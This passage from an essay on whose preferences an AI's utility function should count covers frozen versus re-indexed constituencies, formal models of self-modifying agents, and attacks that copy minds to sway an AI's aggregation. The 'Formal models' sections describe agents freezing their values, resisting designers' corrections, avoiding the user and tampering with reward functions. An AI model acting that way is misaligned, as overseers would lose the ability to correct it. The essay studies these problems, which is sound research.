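The commenter wedrifid nevertheless thought the frozen outcome was right. He considered utilitarianism naive and thought U″ was at least coherent enough to implement without a catastrophic or absurd result. Many people alive today have altruistic preferences that could cover future people, and he saw no other reason to include future people. His own moral philosophy was that the universe should satisfy *his* preferences, and that altruism and cooperation follow from that. Another commenter, amcknight, found this arbitrary and asked why the universe shouldn't satisfy amcknight's preferences instead.

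A commenter called jimmy gave a more practical defence. He wanted an AI to maximise his own utility, which included some concern for others, and regarded anything beyond that as cooperation. Cooperation is worthwhile, he argued, because more supporters make a project more likely to succeed. The AI's designers should therefore average over the people they can easily trade with, and people alive at the time are the easiest to trade with.

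This makes T₀ less arbitrary, because it separates people who can help or hinder the project from people who can't. But the line isn't quite in the right place, because a baby born the day before T₀ has no more to offer the designers than one born the day after. If the first baby counts, it must be because the designers or their partners care about her, and they may care just as much about the second.

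Another argument, from a commenter called Nanani, is that people can only guess what the dead or the unborn want, so an AI should give more weight to preferences it can observe. This is a reason for caution about clearing the forest early. Suppose the AI counted all 40 people from the start and gave each newcomer a probability p of preferring farmland and 1 − p of sharing the tastes of the ten. Farmland would have an expected score of 80 + 180p and the forest 320 − 180p, so the AI would choose farmland only if p were above two thirds. But once the newcomers arrived, it could ask them. Uncertainty about their preferences therefore favours waiting, whereas freezing its values would make the AI ignore their answer.

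### Counting everyone who could exist

Wei Dai suggested that the economist Robin Hanson might have a solution, because his approach tried to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of people who could exist but never will. Hanson calls his view "dealism" and thinks of a moral rule as an implicit deal. The possibilities range from a dictator imposing his own passing preferences on everything to a deal that gives weight to every creature that has ever existed or could exist.

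Hanson warned in the discussion that anything short of the widest deal may be a slippery slope. People might first ignore possible creatures, then future creatures, then animals, then people with low intelligence, until the deal covered only the project's own members and their friends. He asked what other principle could determine who is included.

RobinZ replied that giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function would produce no ranking, since for each one there is another with exactly opposite preferences. In the example, every possible person who would rate the forest 6 units above farmland has a counterpart who would rate it 6 units below, so the two options tie. Wei Dai agreed and said he had raised equal weights only to show that Hanson's solution was incomplete.

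Hanson answered that this made the rule impotent rather than wrong. To break the tie, he said, the AI would create creatures that existing creatures would like to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences. That would treat the newcomers better than U″ does, because their preferences would count once they existed. But the existing people would still decide who was created, and the ten would presumably choose people who liked forests.

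Hanson's wide constituency is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a deal. Wei Dai asked why animals should get any weight if they have so little to offer in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that creatures count both for what they can offer and because others with something to offer care about them. Another participant, mattnewport, replied that chickens have nothing to offer him but their meat, and that the view sounded more like "might is right" than utilitarianism.

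Future people likewise can't offer anything to the people building an AI today, so on this account they count only if someone in the present cares about them. This is very close to jimmy's position and to U″. A rule that gave weight to future people for their own sake would need a different justification and would have to specify which possible people count.

### Freezing, rewinding or leaving things alone

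Wei Dai returned to changing values in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), which considers an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, until it cares only about itself. An AI of this kind would stop its values from changing, because by its current standard that is the best way to protect them.

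A human being might respond differently. Wei Dai thinks an AI would judge its way of making decisions only by that method's own standards, while people also use something he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". Someone might conclude that the changes in her values had been mistakes and try to undo them. If she undid them all, she would no longer be selfish. She might also keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she valued using a method that wasn't too alien to her.

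Rewinding has the opposite effect on an AI with U′, because the set of people it counts grows as people are born. If it returned to its earliest values after the 30 arrived, it would stop counting them and keep the forest for the ten. So the advice to undo changes in one's values can make an agent more generous, as it does the selfish agent, or less generous, as it does the re-indexed one.

The discussion of that post includes a case in which creating someone triggers the change in values. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both of its future selves and wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units. Afterwards, the chooser cares only about itself and takes the 1 unit, so the egoist would like to change its values before it is copied. Unlike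 the freeze in the forest, this change would benefit the newcomers as a group, who would get 2 units in total instead of 1.

An AI can also behave like a frozen agent without modifying itself. According to LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory is meant to deal with conflicts between an agent's desires at different times. If the AI in the forest used its original utility function to choose a complete plan and treated it as binding, it would keep the forest, just as an AI with U″ would. This would make its decisions consistent, but it wouldn't settle whose preferences the AI should have started with.

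DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Hedden's time-slice rationality to doubt that rationality requires this kind of consistency. But the AI switches to U″ because the ten people will be better satisfied if it does, not out of a duty to be consistent.

*People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* describes an alternative to freezing, in which an AI expects human values to change and has no instruction to prevent it. Such an AI would try not to make its future task harder or do things that people would later regret, so it might balance present values against the ones it predicts. In the forest example, it might delay irreversible clearing but also avoid promising the ten that the trees will stand for ever.

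However, omitting an instruction to prevent change isn't enough for this. An AI with U′ has no such instruction, yet it still has a reason to freeze, because its present function doesn't include the newcomers' future satisfaction. It will prepare for their preferences only if its present function already gives those preferences some weight, directly or because the people it now serves want it to.

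## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their utility function

Wei Dai's argument that an AI would switch from U′ to U″ is informal. Mathematical models of self-modifying agents give more exact conditions under which an agent would freeze its utility function, leave it alone, or change it to something else. The main models don't include births, so applying them to a growing population takes an extra step.

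### Omohundro's argument for protecting goals

Most of this work starts from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in the proceedings of a 2008 conference. Steve Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will protect its utility function from modification unless its designers counteract the tendency. The AI judges its options by its current utility function. If that function changed, its later self would work towards something else, and the result would usually be worse as judged by the current function.

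In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an AI that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would actively work against its original goal. Omohundro also thinks forbidding self-modification is hopeless, because an AI with a built-in revulsion to editing its own code could build another agent to run the new code, or add a layer of software on top of its own and edit that.

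He allows three exceptions. An AI might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the AI for storing a zero in place of the function. It might delete parts of a very large function that it never expected to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and make this known to deter others from harming it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, similarly argue that an AI might change its utility function to become better at cooperating and bargaining. An AI that counted only present people could, for this reason, start counting newcomers if it needed their parents' help.

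A re-indexed function makes "protecting the utility function" ambiguous, though it is not one of Omohundro's exceptions. The AI could protect either the rule of counting whoever exists or the ranking that this rule gives it today. Omohundro's reasoning supports protecting the ranking. The AI that loves books resists the arsonist's change because books would burn, and an AI that now wants to keep a forest has a similar reason to resist a change that would make it cut the trees down.

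### Three scoring rules

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into theorems and identifies situations where it fails. At each step in the paper's model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be its current one. The utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history so far. The agent adds up these numbers over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

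Let uₜ be the utility function the agent has at step t, and let hₖ be the history up to the end of step k. An agent at step t could score a plan in three ways:

- The hedonistic rule adds up γᵏ⁻ᵗ·uₖ₊₁(hₖ) over all future steps k, so it judges each step by the function the agent will have just afterwards.
- The ignorant rule adds up γᵏ⁻ᵗ·uₜ(hₖ), using the present function throughout, and assumes that the agent will stick to its present plan even if its function changes.
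- The realistic rule also adds up γᵏ⁻ᵗ·uₜ(hₖ), but it predicts what the agent will actually do with whatever function it has by then.

Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. Under the hedonistic rule, it does best by installing a function that assigns 1 to every history. Its score is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. It no longer has any reason to play good chess, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to survive and keep its perfect score.

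Under the ignorant rule, the AI is indifferent to the bug. It expects to keep playing good chess even if its utility function changes, so rewriting the function neither raises nor lowers its score. It won't seek out the change but might make it by accident. Under the realistic rule, the AI predicts that a later self with a perfect score would have no reason to win, so it leaves the function alone.

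Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best plan by its original utility function, every later version of it will also act optimally by that function. The agent may still modify itself, perhaps to run faster, but its choices won't get worse by that function. The proof covers only the situations the agent reaches, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that the agent seems to be winning.

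### What each rule implies before a birth

In the forest example, U′ rates keeping the forest at 80 and clearing it at 20 before the 30 newcomers arrive, and at 140 and 260 afterwards. For simplicity, suppose that the AI scores only the final outcome, and that it can either leave U′ alone or freeze it at the original ten people. (Dividing every number by 400 would bring them into the range that the model requires, without changing any of the rankings.)

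| Scoring rule | Leave U′ alone | Freeze at the ten | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 260 | 80 | leaves U′ alone |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | either |
| Realistic | 20 | 80 | freezes |

A hedonistic AI favors creating new people because it will later count their satisfaction as its own success. This is good for those people, but the AI would have an even stronger incentive to fill the world with people who are easy to please. If it could edit its utility function directly, it would ignore people altogether.

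An ignorant AI plans to keep the forest, scores that plan at 80 and assumes it will follow through, so freezing seems to make no difference. It would freeze if the frozen code ran slightly faster and wouldn't if it ran slightly slower, even though 60 units for the ten people depend on whether it freezes. This is naive choice, and the AI's own values are among the things it fails to predict.

Only the realistic AI foresees that it would clear the forest, so it freezes, just as Wei Dai argued.

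### When the function changes by default

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function changes only if the agent acts, which is why their result about realistic agents sounds reassuring. They explicitly exclude changes made by anyone else. But a birth will change a re-indexed utility function, so an agent that wants to keep its current function has to act.

The reasoning behind the theorem still applies. Suppose the best course of action open to the agent scores A by its present utility function. A later self with the same function will aim for A, while one with a different function can't beat A and may fall short. So by the agent's present standard, a change in its function never helps and sometimes hurts. This gives the agent a reason to leave the function alone if it would otherwise stay the same, and a reason to intervene if a birth is about to change it. To prevent the change,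 the agent will give up anything less than the expected shortfall, which is 60 in the forest example.

The 2016 paper mentions a similar problem with agents that learn what people want. If an agent uses the realistic rule and its utility function changes as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. For the same reason, it will resist designers who want to correct a mistake they made in the original function.

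The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the modification itself. People might well respond to a freeze, and if the ten resented it enough, the AI would keep U′.

Designers could try to discourage freezing by subtracting points for every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that this would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code, and that it may be hard to write a penalty for only the harmful ones.

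Mitchell Porter reads U′ as a single score covering all dates. Under this reading, a realistic agent would have no reason to freeze, but it would again have a motive to replace people.

### Agents that ignore their own inconsistency

The ignorant agent's indifference can be useful, although it looks like a defect in the chess example. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward. A computer program called the reward function calculates the reward, and a user can update this program.

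In their main example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want it to collect diamonds, but by mistake its reward function starts out paying for rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on certain squares to change the function itself. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

- A standard agent maximises the reward it will receive, so it changes the function to pay for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
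- An agent that considers its own time inconsistency judges the future by its current function. It foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user.
- An agent that ignores its own time inconsistency also judges the future by its current function, but it plans as if it would always be in control of its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

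Of the three agents, only the ignoring agent does what the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between a considering agent and an ignoring agent depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

The designers of U′ want the AI's values to change when someone is born, so an agent that ignores its own inconsistency seems to suit them. It won't freeze, and it won't prevent births to protect its current ranking. But it also won't prepare for the changes in its values, so it is naive, like the agent that spent 99,000 units on releases from the factory.

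Its indifference also depends on the reward function being private, which Everitt and colleagues assume, meaning that the function has no direct effect on the world. If others can see the function, an agent may want to change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. A list of the people an AI counts would be hard to keep private in this sense, since parents might behave differently if they knew that their children would be added.

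A birth also changes the world along with the agent's utility function. A newcomer needs food and land, so even an agent that doesn't care what its future values are may want to prevent her birth for the sake of the people it already counts. In the grid, by contrast, the designers can separate the update to the function from everything else that happens.

Whether an AI considers or ignores its inconsistency may depend on technical choices that designers make for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally produce agents that consider it, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, naturally produces agents that ignore it. (SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent goes on to do. Q-learning estimates it from the best that the agent could do next.)

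### Treating changes as evidence

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for updates without resisting them. Such an agent assumes there is one correct reward function, which it doesn't fully know, and treats anything the user does as evidence about it. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. Armstrong similarly concluded that if a value-learning agent holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions, designers can completely remove its incentive to manipulate what it learns.

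This works when there is something to learn, such as whether the 30 newcomers will really prefer farmland. But the re-indexed AI in the forest already knows what they will prefer. It leaves them out because they don't exist yet.

The designers could tell the AI that the correct utility function counts everyone who will ever exist, so that each birth gives it more information about whom that function includes. The AI would then have no reason to freeze its utility function, but it would give weight to people before they were born, which U′ was supposed to avoid.

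### How much an agent can lose by not looking ahead

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended Strotz's result to agents whose weights on future rewards can change as they age. They proved that such an agent's plans remain consistent in every environment only if each change multiplies all the weights on the remaining rewards by the same factor. The weights can otherwise follow any pattern. For example, an agent that cares equally about every day until a fixed date is consistent, but one that always cares only about today and tomorrow is not.

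To show how badly the second agent can behave, they let it choose when to collect a single reward. The reward is 1/2 if the agent takes it immediately, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two steps, and so on. Because the agent looks only two steps ahead, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward.

A re-indexed agent can fall into the same trap because of births, even if it cares about the whole future of everyone alive. For example, a settlement might have one old person and one young person. Each year the old person dies, the young person becomes old, and a baby is born. The agent can open a pension fund once, and the fund pays whoever is old that year. The payment is 1/2 in the first year, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and continues to rise in the same pattern.

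In the first year, the AI decides to wait, because today's young person will then get 2/3 next year, while today's old person would get only 1/2 if the fund opened now. The next year there is a new baby, who would get 3/4 if the AI waited again. A naive AI puts off opening the fund every year, so nobody ever receives a pension. If no babies had been born after the first year, it would have opened the fund in the second year.

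Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows about its inconsistency could treat its future selves as opponents in a game. They prove that, under some technical conditions, such a game has at least one solution from which no future self wants to depart. The pension example has two solutions, in which the AI opens the fund in either the first odd-numbered year or the first even-numbered year it reaches. Each self waits if it expects its successor to open the fund, and otherwise opens it.

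The first AI would prefer the even-numbered solution, which gives 2/3 instead of 1/2. But its successor could reason the same way and choose a solution in which it, too, waits. Lattimore and Hutter see this problem of multiple solutions as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights. A freeze would solve the problem from the first AI's point of view, because an AI that permanently counted the first two people would open the fund in the second year.

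Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small changes in the weights cause only small losses. By the original standard, the agent's loss can't exceed the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times, apart from an arbitrarily small amount. They construct cases in which the loss comes close to this limit. If a similar bound held for births, adding one person to a large population would cause little loss, because the ranking would hardly change. But small differences add up, and over a century births and deaths replace almost the whole constituency.

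### Eight ways to score changing preferences

A designer who wants to avoid both the freeze and the naive mistakes has to choose a better function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight candidates. Its model has one person whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI does, so it doesn't test a changing set of people. But both cases require deciding which preferences to use when evaluating each part of a history.

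In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further exposure +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, it will choose to influence him once it plans at least three steps ahead. If it uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he stays one, and the AI would draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and U″ does the same with a constituency.

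An AI that acts on a person's initial preferences can also produce someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI could encourage him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and want to stop. An AI that served his initial ambition would keep him working as a poet indefinitely. Newly created people face the same danger if the AI counts only the preferences of people who existed at the start.

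All eight objectives have counterparts for a changing population. The table applies them to the forest and to the earlier case in which the AI can kill the ten and create 1,000 people who want only a blue sky. If the AI does nothing, the forest stays standing in the first case and nobody else arrives in the second.

| Objective | People who would count | The forest | Replacing the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
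| Real-time reward | those alive at each step | clears it after the newcomers arrive | yes, over enough steps |
| Final reward | those alive at the end | clears it | yes |
| Initial reward | those alive at the start | keeps it | no |
| Natural shifts | those who would be alive at each step if the AI did nothing | clears it after the newcomers would have arrived | no |
| Constrained real-time | those alive at each step, provided that the AI doesn't affect who they are | clears it after the newcomers arrive | no |
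| Myopic | those alive now, looking one step ahead | clears it after the newcomers arrive | no |
| Privileged | whoever the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | every constituency that could arise, each with a veto | keeps it | no |

U′ is not on the list, but it behaves like the initial-reward objective if the AI resets the initial time to the present at each decision. This resetting gives the AI a reason to freeze.

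The natural shifts approach looks like the most attractive alternative for a population. The AI counts newcomers who were coming anyway, and it can't change whom it counts by preventing births or creating people. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar approach for reward functions, in which the agent follows the function it would have had if it had behaved in a fixed, safe way.

But the idea works much less well for births than for preferences. The timing of a conception affects who is born, so most babies would soon be children who would not have existed without the AI, and its utility function would never count them. The AI would be serving a population that existed only in its predictions. The designers could make the function count positions instead of particular people, so that a couple's first child counted whoever she was, but they would then need a rule for matching actual children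 to predicted ones.

Carroll and colleagues already consider the constrained objective too cautious, because in most of their examples it does not let the AI act. If it also prohibited any effect on who is born, it would be almost useless, because nearly every useful action has such an effect.

A myopic AI has no incentive to freeze its values now to protect something later, because it ignores the distant future. For the same reason, it would be willing to bury toxic waste that will leak in forty years. Carroll and colleagues find no planning horizon that removes every incentive for bad influence. Short-sighted recommendation systems, for example, may favour clickbait because they ignore the trust they will lose. Systems that plan further ahead can avoid this mistake but can also find more profitable ways to change what people want.

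Giving every constituency a veto prevents the AI from making things worse, by anyone's standard, than if it did nothing. But in the forest, it also lets ten people block a change that would benefit 30 others far more. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The researchers remain fairly optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh changing preferences.

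### A robot that closes off its own options

An agent can also gain from binding itself when nobody is born or changes their mind. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in a 2020 post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. A robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button. To discourage side effects, its designers penalise it whenever a move changes how easily it could reach a red button, compared with standing still for that turn. The baseline for comparison therefore resets at every step, rather like the constituency of U′.

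The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves but incurs a large penalty because it passes within three squares of the red one. A 46-move detour reduces the penalty but delays the reward. Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. The robot incurs one penalty for doing this, but can then take the direct route without any more, because being closer to the red button no longer makes the button easier to reach.

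The robot gives up an option that it wouldn't have used, purely because having the option affects its score. Unlike Ulysses, it isn't guarding against a temptation, since it has no desire to press the red button and would never have gone south.

Armstrong finds that the robot has a similar incentive if the designers compare its position with where it started, so the resetting baseline isn't essential. The incentive arises because the penalty depends on what the robot *could* do, which the robot can change. The robot is therefore more like the harm minimiser, whose ranking can also change when an option disappears, than like the re-indexed agent.

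## Creating agents in order to change whose preferences count

An agent with a re-indexed utility function serves whoever exists, so anyone who can create people can change what it does. The factory's operator took the agent's money by creating victims and charging the agent for their release. Someone else might instead create people who all want what he wants, so that the agent will help him get it.

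Suppose ten islanders want to keep a beach and an eleventh wants a hotel on it. The AI that runs the island gives an option one point for each person who wants it, so the beach scores 10 and the hotel scores 1. The man who wants the hotel then makes copies of himself, who all want it too. With nine copies, the two options tie at 10. When he makes the tenth, the hotel scores 11 and the AI builds it.

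If the hotel is worth 100 units to him, he will pay up to 10 units for each copy. The islanders could respond by copying themselves, and whoever could make copies most cheaply would then win.

Before the copying starts, a sophisticated AI would give up anything less than 9 points, the difference between the beach and the hotel, to stop the man or to freeze its utility function at the original eleven people. Once the copies exist, though, it favors the option they prefer.

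Taking account of how strongly people feel means the man needs more copies, but it doesn't prevent the attack. If keeping the beach is worth 5 points to each islander and the hotel is worth 1 point to the man and to each copy, he needs 50 copies instead of 10. He also doesn't have to make exact copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that designers could give minds that run on computers preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, and perhaps preferences stronger than any human's.

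Standard utility theory has no common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Some methods avoid this problem by giving every agent an equal say, but Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Under such a method, the man could shift the result toward hotels by filling the island with thermostats that prefer them.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

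Wei Dai described a much larger attack of this kind in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a very short story posted on LessWrong in June 2010. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would then act on the wishes that people largely shared, and leave options open where their wishes diverged.

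In the story, it is 2045 and a villain, Dr. Evil, learns that another group's AI will start extrapolating in a week, giving equal weight to every human being. He can't finish his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as software. A trillion copies would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 per cent of the weight. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but nearly identical files compress very well. In case the AI treats identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience, and the trillion copies still just fit.

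The same thing could happen without bad intent. One commenter imagined a scientist who splits himself into trillions of branches, each testing a different hypothesis, and who happens to be in the middle of a problem when the AI counts everyone.

Yudkowsky said that coherence was not a simple majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. This doesn't help against Dr. Evil, whose copies are in the majority and could also have strong, clear preferences.

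Mitchell Porter thought the attack misunderstood the proposal. He saw extrapolation as more like working out an ethical theory from the way human minds make decisions, which wouldn't require the AI to examine every brain. On that view, a trillion copies of one brain would add very little. But numbers do matter in Yudkowsky's account, since he considers it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

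Other commenters thought that Dr. Evil's plan might fail. If he wants to rule the world personally, each copy wants to rule and doesn't want the others to, so their wishes largely cancel out. JoshuaZ replied that the attack would still work if Dr. Evil wanted the world to have *a* Dr. Evil in charge, or wanted to destroy it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) similarly observes that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. The man on the island has such a goal if he doesn't mind which copy owns the hotel.

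The writer Scott Alexander suggested that the AI could deter this by committing itself to killing all the copies of anyone who had made a trillion of them, so that nobody who understood its code would try. Wei Dai asked which utility function would lead the AI to do this. If Dr. Evil already has 99 per cent of the weight, carrying out the threat would make things worse by the AI's own standard. Alexander conceded that the AI would stop the next person who tried the trick but wouldn't punish the first.

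### Choosing a date

If the island's AI freezes its utility function to count only the original eleven people's preferences, the beach wins by 10 to 1 no matter how many copies follow.

But if the man learns the date in advance and makes ten copies the day before, the AI will permanently favour the hotel, even if the islanders later have a hundred children who would rather have a beach. With a re-indexed function, those children could have reversed the decision. Freezing therefore makes it more valuable to create agents early. A published date gives people a motive to fight over an AI's starting conditions, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

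One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested carrying out the extrapolation in secret, but admitted to being suspicious of any organisation that did so. Another possibility is to count only the people alive at a past date, such as the year 2000, since nobody can now add people to that population. This would also defeat another attack raised in the discussion, killing everyone who disagrees, because a frozen AI would go on counting the victims. A re-indexed AI stops counting the dead, so the man on the island could get his hotel with five murders and five copies.

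However, an AI that started work in 2045 with a list from 2000 would leave out everyone under 45. The list would also favour the groups that had grown fastest in the twentieth century. The commenter who raised the idea asked why a list from 1900 wouldn't be fairer, and what made Dr. Evil's population growth less legitimate than all the growth before it.

Gunnar Zarncke answered that Dr. Evil had made copies of himself to gain influence over the AI. A user called Jiro objected that massacres had also changed whose preferences were counted, and nobody proposed adding millions of Carthaginians to make up for what Rome did. Zarncke replied that Rome hadn't been trying to influence an AI. But if intentions decide whose preferences count, the scientist's trillions of branches all count and Dr. Evil's copies don't, although neither group chose how it came into existence.

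A more flexible approach is to start with a restricted group and let it admit others. Yudkowsky would start with humanity as it exists and let people's extrapolated wishes decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. The commenter Blueberry suggested starting with biological adults born before about 2005 and excluding even people whose parents had used IVF until the first group admitted them. Nancy Lebovitz pointed out that children may know things about their own needs that most adults have forgotten. Under this approach, whether newcomers count also depends on people who may lose by admitting them. If the island's original residents voted on whether to count the copies, ten of the eleven would have a reason to refuse.

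Counting every human who *could* exist would not require a date, but Wei Dai replied that the AI would need a definition of a human mind. If it counted all minds within a certain distance of a typical one, whoever chose the typical mind would control the result. If it used the average of existing minds, Dr. Evil could move the average by copying himself.

### Giving similar minds less weight

Blueberry also considered weighting people by their hours of unique experience. If Dr. Evil has lived for 300,000 hours, a copy that differs from him by one hour would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry thought that ten trillion of these copies could still outweigh humanity, but they would count as only about 33 million people. Dr. Evil would need more than 2 quadrillion copies to outweigh 7 billion people, so the rule makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

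Blueberry's other suggestion is to give each additional mind with the same utility function less weight. The first copy would count for a tenth as much as the original, the next for a hundredth, and so on. However many copies Dr. Evil made, he and his copies together would never count for more than 10/9 of one person.

It is hard to decide how similar two minds must be before they count for less than two people. If agreeing about the beach is enough, the ten islanders also count as barely more than one person, and the AI is almost indifferent between the beach and the hotel. If two minds have to agree about everything, the man can make his copies count separately by giving each a different favourite song. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two unrelated people.

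Another commenter, Tiiba, compared a similar proposal to an election with one vote for each party, in which a tiny fringe group would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. These rules protect people with unusual views, but they reduce the influence of people who independently reached the same view as many others.

### Copied options and copied voters

Voting theory has a condition called independence of clones, but it concerns cloned candidates rather than cloned voters. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, generalised the idea that similar candidates shouldn't spoil an election by splitting the vote. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, and a rule is independent of clones if adding or removing them makes no real difference to the result.

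Some voting rules reward the supporters of an option for proposing a near-copy, or clone, of it. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, and each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. A wins by 60 points to 40. B's supporters then propose B2, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below B. B now beats A by 140 points to 120, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

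| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| B2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B now wins, although 60 of the 100 voters still prefer A. Tideman's proposed rule, ranked pairs, uses voters' rankings to compare options two at a time and gives priority to the largest majorities. A beats both B and B2 by 60 to 40, so A still wins. The original rule was independent of clones in all but a small range of cases. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) introduced a tie-breaking method that made it independent in every case.

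*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) discusses the condition as a possible requirement for AI systems that learn from many people's judgements. In its example, a group is choosing a restaurant, and someone argues that the two floors of a Chinese restaurant should count as separate options. Real restaurants seldom have clones, but an AI can easily produce many versions of the same answer. More recent work on alignment, including *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), also cites Tideman's paper.

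But the condition only covers copies of options, and the copies here are of voters. The island has only two options, so ranked pairs is the same as majority rule. After the tenth copy, the hotel wins by 11 to 10.

Extending the condition to voters doesn't work either. Suppose a rule depends only on people's preferences, treats all people alike and both options alike, and gives the same result after someone copies a voter. With one person on each side, the result must be a tie. If the person who prefers the beach makes nine copies, the result must still be a tie. But those ten have the same preferences as ten separate islanders who happen to agree, so the result must be a tie on the island too. A rule that counts independent people and ignores copies therefore has to use information about where people came from.

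### Votes for minds that are cheap to copy

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a rule that does use this information. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One way would be to make the creator share his vote with his copies. On the island, the man and his ten copies would then have one eleventh of a vote each, and the beach would win by 10 to 1. Zarncke had made a similar comparison with inheritance, where children born after the death share their parent's portion.

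Sharing votes removes the political motive for copying oneself, but it doesn't cover someone who designs new minds from scratch, or a company that has no vote to share. Bostrom and Shulman think once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies will have to either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate their production. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* mentions permits and quotas, and argues that people would accept such limits on human reproduction too if anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

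These rules protect existing voters, but the copies may have real claims of their own. If the islanders voted on whether to delete all eleven versions of the man, the eleven would share one vote against ten. A copy that had lived separately for thirty years might disagree with its creator about almost everything and still have only a fraction of a vote.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But they add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that people have less reason to make them. This is a better argument for limiting the copies' votes than for ignoring their interests. The AI could leave the copies out when deciding about the hotel and still count the harm to them if someone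 wanted to delete them.

Another approach divides resources in advance, so that less depends on the count. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into well-being, and the other 0.01 per cent to humans. Measured by total well-being, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving those minds everything. It might also be over 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

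The bargain is attractive before the digital minds exist, but once they do, a re-indexed agent would want to break it, because the minds would gain more from the last 0.01 per cent than humans would lose. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making such an arrangement last. One of their suggestions is to use Dr. Evil's method to protect a minority, by creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement.

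They also ask whether it is objectionable to design minds to consent. Parents try to pass on their values, but many people would be more troubled by parents who engineered specific attitudes into their children's genes. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not be enough to protect digital minds, especially if the consent was engineered or if an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge, exploited underclass.

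## A government planner who weighs the living and the unborn

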